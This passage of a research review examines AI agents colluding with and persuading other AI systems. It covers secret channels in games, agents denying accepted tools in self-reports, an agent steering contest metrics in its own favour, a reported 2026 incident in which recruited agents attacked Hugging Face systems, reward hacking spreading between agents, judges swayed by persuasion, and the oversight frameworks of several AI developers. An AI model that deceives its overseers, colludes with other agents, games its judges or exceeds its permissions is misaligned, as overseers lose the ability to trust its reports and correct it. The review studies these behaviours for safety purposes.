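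The source of the offer also mattered. The standard text attributed the tool to the game's designer. Without that attribution, acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to zero for the small Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary agent making the same offer would have to lie to claim the designer's authority.

Newer models are more selective, but their choices also depend on how the channel is described. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the openly unfair channel in 6% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 in none and Claude Opus 5 in all. All four always accepted it when the description was neutral.

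A single unwilling partner could prevent most alliances. DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 5% of DeepSeek's attempts led to an alliance. Skill at recruiting would make the most difference here, but the study used a standard invitation. Letting DeepSeek write its own invitation and answer Claude's objections would test whether it could persuade Claude to join.

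Zeng and Rudzicz also observed what happened after alliances formed, using four small open models. About 74% of the private messages in Liar's Bar included a promise not to challenge the partner. Allied players' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. Gains that large gave both members a good reason to keep the promise without any pressure.

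Members may hide an alliance from the people running the system. The researchers asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When the questioner could see only the model's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a secret tool, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 also sometimes denied having accepted fair tools, so its denials were not limited to collusion. Tests of collusion should therefore use the system's logs to identify members.

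#### An agreement among rivals

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model were translating the same program into different languages. Only one language could win, so agreeing on one meant that two agents would fail their users. Although this gave most of the agents a reason to refuse, 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best.

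In one case, an agent was assigned the programming language Rust and considered which measures would look neutral but favour it. In its private reasoning, it warned against being seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents lost the contest and abandoned their users' instructions.

The Rust agent proposed the performance measures, so it could influence the result without making a false statement, much as a prosecutor can by choosing what to investigate. The users of the other two agents could reasonably object. But Rust programs are usually fast, so Rust might have won on any sensible measure. Repeating the contest with measures chosen by someone neutral would show how much the agent gained by proposing its own.

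### Measuring what a coalition gains

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured agents' actions and messages separately, because a coalition can discuss cheating without achieving anything, or favour its members without discussing it. The agents were supposed to cooperate on assigning software tasks, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Some formed a coalition, usually with a private channel.

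The measure of actions uses regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice:

regret = best reward available to the agent, given everyone else's choices − reward it received

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose four assistants choose software tasks, and those of Ana and Ben form a coalition.

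| Assistant | Best reward available | Reward received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's (coalition) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben's (coalition) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Cara's | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev's | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. If the advantage is 0.5 when the same agents have no private channel, the channel added 3 points. (Nakamura and colleagues sometimes rescale the score so that 0.5 means neither side has an advantage.)

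This score works well for detecting outsiders who chose badly when they had a better option, as they would if the coalition had misled them. It can miss a coalition that takes the best tasks first. If Ana's and Ben's assistants have already claimed everything worth doing, Cara's may be left with one dull task. Choosing it gives her assistant zero regret, even though the coalition has left her worse off. The researchers also measured how far the whole group's reward fell below the best possible, which can reveal some of this harm.

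A language model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for evidence of collusion. The researchers tested 19 models, first with only a private channel between two agents and then with an added instruction to maximise those two agents' combined reward. They compared both setups with a group that had no private channel.

| Condition | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
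|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from the first row that most models tend to collude unprompted, but the evidence is weak. 11 of 19 models showed some increase, and about half would by chance even if the channel had no effect. In their example of an unprompted private message, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

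Across models, the scores for actions and messages had a slightly negative correlation (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), so neither score can replace the other. Some agents planned to collude but often didn't follow through, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A judge that read only the messages would have overestimated what those agents achieved.

#### What persuasion adds

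Nakamura and colleagues also told coalitions to influence the other agents by presenting poor choices as good ones, claiming authority, or offering favours and asking for something in return. A coalition succeeded if its own regret fell below that of a coalition that didn't try to persuade anyone.

At least one of the three methods helped in every combination of model and communication network except one. Chance alone could often produce this result, because if each method were equally likely to help or hurt, at least one would appear to help seven times out of eight. Presenting poor choices as good ones was the most reliable method. The other two sometimes backfired, multiplying the coalition's regret by as much as 2.65 and 2.77, because the members competed for the same task.

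The researchers conclude that persuasion works when it relies on false claims that are hard to check. Such claims are deceptive, so these results provide little evidence about honest persuasion. More aggressive instructions didn't necessarily help. In a test with six Kimi K2 agents, two of which were colluding, a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward produced a larger advantage than instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation.

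Control over resources also affected the results. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their goals more reliably than coalitions of department agents. A model could therefore look like a skilled manipulator because of its role, much as a persistent agent has more influence at the centre of a network.

#### Whether the other agents notice

A coalition that relies on false claims needs targets that believe them. Anthropic tested whether an agent would believe false claims by having it make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable.

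As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The liar was a script, so the experiment measured the targets' susceptibility, not any model's ability to lie. The test may also be easier for the targets than a real case, since a capable liar would choose claims that no other source could contradict.

Groups can also reach the wrong decision when nobody lies. In another experiment, Anthropic gave each of four agents some facts that all four shared and some that only it had. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and the private ones showed which option was right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A coalition could exploit this by withholding a decisive fact.

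Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences against coalitions. Verifying claims reduced the spread of a coalition's misinformation, and auditing the private channel reduced collusion.

### Influence or shared information

The 2026 incidents involved far more agents than these experiments. In the July incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began communicating and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

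The Cooperative AI Foundation left open how strongly the agents influenced each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, provides more evidence. It examines about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

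Most of the communication appears to be information sharing. The investigators classified about 37,000 messages as information or ideas and 19,000 as questions or requests, but fewer than 4,000 as coordination. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that unauthorised communication usually began when agents stored notes for themselves, not when they tried to reach others.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model analyse why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, including these:

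| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or gain access to the system that scored their work | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To help their peers | 21 |

Many of these agents had a task that was accidentally impossible, and the message board mainly gave them opportunities to cheat. But the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out some of what influenced it. Agents were often unclear about how the attack would help them, so their confidence that it would may have come from the other agents.

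#### Recruiters and reluctant members

Some of the influence was direct. One agent organised hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of time and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own results but might help the other agents.

One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the results could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed the time it had left against the benefit to the group and decided to go ahead, but the investigators didn't confirm that it followed through.

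This is the clearest case here of an agent persuading a wavering member to keep cooperating with the group. Its argument relied on the agents' belief that a check by the scoring system would disqualify them, but as the investigators understand it, OpenAI wasn't running that check. The recruiter probably believed it too, so its claim was probably a mistake and not deception. OpenAI, whose test the agents were supposed to be taking, would still have objected to the whole exchange.

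Cartel theory predicts that members will try to free-ride on others' work, but the investigators didn't notice this. Many agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own task. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI partly attributes this behavior to training in which agents worked under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents. If so, the recruiters may have succeeded more because their targets were susceptible than because of their own skill.

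Agents sometimes restrained each other. One asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. But such cases were rare, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

The other two incidents in the Cooperative AI Foundation's review provide less evidence of agents recruiting each other. In one, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and one copy pressured a software maintainer, rather than another agent, to accept malicious code. In the other, a hacking group used a team of Claude agents for espionage, but people had organised the team.

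#### Separating the two in an experiment

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent worked on a programming problem and could see the code of six neighbours. The researchers planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

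A neighbour's code shows both that someone is cheating and how to do it, so this result doesn't separate the effect of seeing someone cheat from the effect of learning the method. In another test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest attempts fail, while none cheated when they had seen no earlier attempts. No one had set an example of cheating, but the agents may have learned from the failures that honest work was unlikely to succeed.

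*The Troy Moment* (2026) tracks influence more closely by recording separately whether an agent saw a peer's message, cited it, checked it or acted on it. In tests of single agents, models tended to treat news that a peer had broken a rule as irrelevant or as a trap. This is some evidence that a peer's example is not enough to make a well-behaved agent misbehave, although one reported example is a much weaker influence than hundreds of active peers.

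An experiment could separate influence from information by giving agents the same facts in different ways. Suppose 5 of 100 agents join a forbidden project when they have no information about it, 40 join when they find the relevant facts in an ordinary log file, and 55 join when a peer tells them the same facts and asks for help. The information would account for 35 percentage points and the peer's request for another 15. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have run this comparison on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because they had only its records and couldn't query it.

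## Influence on automated reviewers and judges

Some automated reviewers decide whether code or a proposal can go ahead, as in Smith and colleagues' experiment, and some monitor other agents. Others, usually called judges, grade answers. Developers also use judges' scores as rewards to train new models. A model that sways its judge during training earns rewards for wrong answers, and so learns to sway judges more.

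### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can approve work that it should reject, and it can reject work that it should approve. Tests of manipulation tend to count only wrongful approvals, because those are what an influencer with flawed work wants. But a reviewer can avoid them without any skill. Suppose three reviewers each check 100 flawed programs and 100 sound ones:

| Reviewer | Flawed programs approved | Flawed programs approved after persuasion | Sound programs rejected |
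|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reads the code | 10 | 25 | 8 |

A test that counted only wrongful approvals would rank a reviewer that rejects everything above one that reads the code. Nobody can manipulate a reviewer that rejects everything, but it is useless because it approves nothing. A reviewer has to read the code to be useful, and doing so also opens it to persuasion.

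Overall accuracy depends on the mix of sound and flawed work, so it doesn't solve the problem. If 95 of every 100 programs are sound, a reviewer that approves everything is right 95% of the time.

Smith and colleagues tested reviewers only on flawed work, so their experiment measured only wrongful approvals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted deception about data protection, but the results can't show whether it recognised the violations or would have rejected most proposals anyway.

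### Raising the marks of wrong solutions

Mathematics is a good subject for testing a judge because wording can't make a wrong solution right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without seven kinds of added persuasive sentences that left the mathematics unchanged.

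Persuasion often raised the judges' scores for wrong solutions. Among the four judges with detailed results, the largest rise from one kind of persuasion was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two kinds raised another judge's scores by up to 10.6%. Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. For example, Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8B version.

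Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but their evidence for GPT-4o is weak. The scores it gave rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of benchmark and type of persuasion, and fell in the other 28. To compare how strongly persuasion moved each judge, the researchers average only the cases where the score rose, and that average would be positive even if scores moved at random. The judges also had a bigger problem than persuasion. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions about 4 points out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade it, though some of them may have deserved partial credit.

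The persuasive sentences came from templates that the researchers wrote, so the experiment measures the judges' susceptibility, not any model's skill at influencing them. It also included only wrong solutions, and persuasion might have raised the scores of correct ones just as much.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features such as needless length sway AI judges. Six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50 good answers and 11 versions of each that had been altered to add such features. The judges generally scored the altered versions lower than the originals.

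Newer judges may well be better at ignoring such features, but the design made this result likely. The researchers chose original answers that GPT-4o had already given top marks, so the altered versions had almost no room to score higher. Some alterations also made the answers worse. One kind introduced factual errors, which a good judge should mark down.

### Ordinary explanations

An influencer may not need special tactics to sway a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image (such as a medical scan or chart), a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct, so the researchers could measure how often judges accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected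 correct ones.

They then added an explanation supporting the proposed answer and left everything else unchanged. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were reasoning a model had written while answering, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques. GPT-5.4 mini wrote them all.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
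| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. Across the 41 techniques, ratings of how persuasive the wording sounded did not correlate with the drop in rejections. However, the persuasive explanations were rewrites that had to keep the original evidence and were only 80 to 100 words long, so the result may not hold for an influencer that can invent evidence or reply to objections.

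The presence of text alone doesn't explain the shift. Generic text with no information about the image made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, by contrast, meaningless filler worked almost as well as real reasoning.

Persuasive explanations swayed judges even on questions they could answer. In a separate test with 70 easy questions, the judges got 93% right when asked directly. The explanations still lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

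The same work with an ordinary explanation is a better baseline for measuring persuasion than a bare answer. In these results, a plain justification causes as large a drop as a persuasive submission, so researchers who used bare answers as the baseline would wrongly attribute the whole drop of 12.5 percentage points to persuasion.

### A laxer standard or a weaker eye

When explanations make a judge reject fewer wrong answers, the judge may have become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or it may have started accepting more answers, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to distinguish these possibilities.

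The theory assumes that every answer gives the judge an impression of how right it looks. Correct answers look more right on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts any answer that looks more right than some threshold. Two numbers then describe the judge. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average impression of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a lower c means a laxer standard. Both are in standard deviations, and researchers can calculate them from the two rejection rates:

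d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas work because the threshold lies c + d′/2 above the average wrong answer and c − d′/2 above the average correct one. The first distance minus the second is d′, and their average is c.

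The results for one judge, Google's Gemma 3-12B, show the difference:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 46.9% (z = −0.078) | 21.9% (z = −0.776) |
| Correct answers rejected | 28.6% (z = −0.565) | 10.7% (z = −1.243) |
| Discriminability, d′ | −0.078 + 0.565 = 0.49 | −0.776 + 1.243 = 0.47 |
| Criterion, c | −0.32 | −1.01 |
| Accuracy | 58% | 53% |

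Gemma rejected less than half as many wrong answers when they came with a justification. It could still distinguish wrong answers from correct ones about as well as before, but it accepted answers much more readily. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points because it also stopped rejecting many correct answers. For the larger Gemma 3-27B, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by 8 to 10 points, but accuracy rose.

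Most judges accepted answers more readily when they saw explanations. The average criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while average discriminability rose by less than 0.1. The confidence intervals for discriminability include moderate changes in either direction. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But Luna became laxer on a second set of images, so its result may not generalize.

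If a judge has only become more lenient, a company could correct for this with a stricter threshold, accepting answers the judge rates "definitely correct" but no longer those it rates "probably correct". No threshold can help a judge that can no longer tell good work from bad. Even with a judge that is only lenient, a threshold strict enough for work with a plausible explanation may be too strict for equally good work without one.

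### When persuasion helps the judge

In all these experiments, the judge heard only one side. Persuasive influencers may instead help a judge if two of them argue for opposing answers, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

The best-known early evidence of AI influence on judges comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a short story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge chose between the answers without seeing the story. For comparison, a lone adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

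| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

The researchers then made the advisers and debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. An adviser that always won would leave the judge right exactly half the time, because it would be arguing for the wrong answer half the time. But the judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because their skill improved more when defending the correct answer than when defending the wrong one.

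Two features of the experiment favoured the correct answer. The judge lacked only information, not reasoning ability, and the debaters could quote the story through a tool that checked whether each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a debater could have made up a different story to fit the wrong answer.

Later experiments removed these advantages, with mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. One model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while wrongful rejections hardly changed, so the critic made judges better at telling good solutions from bad ones rather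 than just stricter.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a lone adviser made no significant difference. Several points of that gain could have come from reconsidering at random, because the human judges started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Results varied more among AI judges,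 with GPT-5.2 improving from 85% to 90% and the small Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%.

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has thousands of chances to discover what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as the reward. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers began to fall as the model learned to win approval for wrong ones.

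The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Its accuracy also held up with further training, which matters more than the small gain at the peak because a developer can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the true answers.

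The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its messages grew longer and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit its messages to 150 words or fewer, which also left it less room to explain real mistakes.

### The gap between overseer and overseen

A reviewer that works well today may fail when a stronger model starts submitting the work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often oversight succeeds from the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game that one of the two wins. Each player has a rating for general ability and another for skill at the particular game, both on the Elo scale described earlier.

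In their model, skill at the game stays flat while a system is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off. The slope determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose the overseer is 400 points weaker in general ability. If game skill rises point for point, the overseer is also 400 points weaker at the game and wins about 9% of the time. If game skill rises half as fast, the gap at the game is 200 points and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If both players have reached the same upper plateau, they are equally skilled at the game and each wins half the time.

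Engels and colleagues applied the model to nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only 73% of the time. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
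| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A weaker overseer can win more than half the time only if the game favours its side, as debate apparently does. In all four games, the overseer became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger.

Training results also suggest that the gap in ability matters. When Kenton and colleagues replaced their judge with an even weaker one, the model learned to exploit it faster, although an extra round of debate made up for this. But a single measure of general ability probably leaves out too much. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to mislead in the mathematics grading, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic's lead over the judge at spotting wrong solutions predicted success better than the judge's own ability did.

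Agents have persuaded the models checking their work in tests such as those by Smith and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some ways faster than the institute had expected.

### Defences

Hwang and colleagues found that telling one judge to ignore attempts at persuasion helped only a little, reducing the effect of some kinds but not others. Asking the judge to explain its evaluation step by step tended to make it more susceptible, because its explanation included the persuasive language. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, however, reasoning made targets more resistant, so it may help some judges and harm others.

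Cai and colleagues tried five short instructions on ten judges. The most effective was to be conservative about accepting answers, which led judges to reject 25% more wrong answers than with explanations alone. Telling judges to work out their own answer first led to a 13% increase. The effect varied greatly between judges. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 23 percentage points but slightly lowered another judge's. Judges still accepted more correct answers than they had without any explanation, but finding out how many correct answers the instruction itself made them reject would require comparing judges given the same explanations with and without it.

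Adding more judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss each debate in panels of seven. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges changed their answer 16.5% of the time if they were right and 8.6% if they were wrong. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Forcing three copies to agree made them less accurate, so a company that uses copies would do better to have them vote separately.

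The evidence is strongest for using an independent critic. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate. Before relying on a critic, they suggest checking whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies what it says. The quotation tool in the 2024 debates made that verification easy. A critic could give a code reviewer similar help by supplying a failing test, which the reviewer can run without trusting either side.

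## How the ability should enter risk thresholds

Defences such as an independent critic cost money and slow work down, so a company has to decide how good a model must be at swaying other models before such defences are necessary. AI developers already make similar decisions about hacking and weapons using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will require extra safeguards.

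### How a capability threshold works

Setting a risk threshold starts with identifying a threat. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Early-warning tests estimate how close a model is to the critical level. Google sets an alert threshold that a model should cross before it can reach the critical level between two assessments. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually includes protecting the model's weights from theft and adding safeguards against misuse. If the model has reached the critical level, Google also requires a safety case before releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

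OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that the company's model Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and little human guidance, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. It was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards before release.

Early tests usually err on the side of caution. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, a model first attempts simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rules out a high cybersecurity risk. Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high-risk until it has completed harder tests. The number of tries matters a great deal, because a model with a 13% chance of success on each try has a 75% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in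 ten independent tries. An agent that can keep resubmitting rejected work has a similar advantage.

A threshold for influence on other models would need the same parts. The threat might be a coding agent that gets a backdoor past an automated reviewer. The level would be a rate of mistaken approvals that the company can't tolerate, and the test would have the agent submit flawed code to that reviewer. If the agent reached that level, a person would have to approve its code.

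### Google's two relevant levels

In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this level and calls it exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional severe harm.

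Google's definition of the level doesn't specify human beliefs, so it could cover machine targets. But Google classifies the level under misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model. The level might therefore apply if a fraudster sent an agent to deceive thousands of purchasing agents, but it would not apply if an agent deceived its own reviewer without anyone asking it to.

Google recommends only moderately strict security for models at this level because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Both reasons are weaker when the targets are AI systems. A manipulative AI can talk to thousands of copies of an AI reviewer in an afternoon, and a deceived copy has no ordinary way to warn the others.

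The other relevant level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can use details of its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. An agent that can persuade an automated reviewer to approve a backdoor can get around basic oversight, so this level is the more likely of the two to apply.

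The level might still miss some capable influencers. Smith and colleagues' influencers needed little situational awareness, because their instructions told them what to achieve and whom to influence. The level also doesn't apply when the target oversees nothing, as when a seller's agent pushes a buyer's agent past its limit. And the response is lighter than for a critical level, since Google carries out periodic risk assessments but doesn't require a safety case.

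### OpenAI's tests of one model against another

OpenAI once had tests that came much closer to measuring this ability. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from another model, which had been told it had $100. In MakeMeSay, one model had to get the target to say a secret codeword without prompting it directly, and lost if the target guessed what was going on. GPT-4o was the target in both tests.

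OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations and won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. It often asked for only two or three dollars, and another OpenAI model succeeded less often but took more money in total. A threshold based on success rate alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order of harm. The scores also need a baseline, since a generous target might give a dollar to anyone who asked.

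These tests informed a threshold for persuading people. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Its highest persuasion level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The tests used GPT-4o in place of a human victim, which has the usual problems of substituting a model for a person.

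OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may protect people, but none requires OpenAI to measure how well a new model can sway other models.

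The same update made "Undermining Safeguards" a research category, for risks that OpenAI was studying but not yet tracking. Swaying an automated reviewer would fit there. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, instead criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Those tests matter here too, because training can make a model that is mediocre at influencing other systems very good at it.

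### OpenAI's rules since 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework restored manipulation as a named risk. The definition covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, such as election interference. OpenAI sets no tiers of ability for this risk, and argues that monitoring after release often deals with such risks better than testing before release.

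The tiers for loss of control are more relevant to machine targets. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many kinds of detection, for example by inserting code flaws that expert reviewers miss. The influencers in Smith and colleagues' experiment sound like Tier 1, since they lied on instruction in a few set scenarios and most of their attempts failed. But an agent that submits hundreds of pieces of work can get several bad ones approved without being reliable.

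In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains some of these rules. Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be a natural place to report whether a model is learning to sway the judge that grades it. Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests checking this by comparing the judge's approval with the model's actual share of correct answers, using problems the developer knows the answers to.

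### Meta, Anthropic and the European Union

Meta's framework has no category for manipulation. Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Persuading the public tends to fail the last condition because it works gradually, and Meta deals with gradual harms elsewhere. Influencing an AI reviewer could meet that condition, since a single mistaken approval might release malicious code that nobody can recall.

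Meta covers two scenarios in which the ability to monitor an AI system is lost. In one, the system disables or corrupts its monitors, which Meta treats as technical sabotage. In the other, it evades them by changing its behaviour to appear compliant. Neither scenario covers an agent that openly submits its work and argues for it, leading the monitor to the wrong conclusion, because the monitor is running normally and has seen everything.

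Meta's screening test could also miss such an agent. The test checks whether a model can carry out a hidden side task while doing its main task well. A model that did badly on this test but was very persuasive wouldn't go on to the more realistic tests of monitoring unless another screening test flagged it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. It has since revised the policy.

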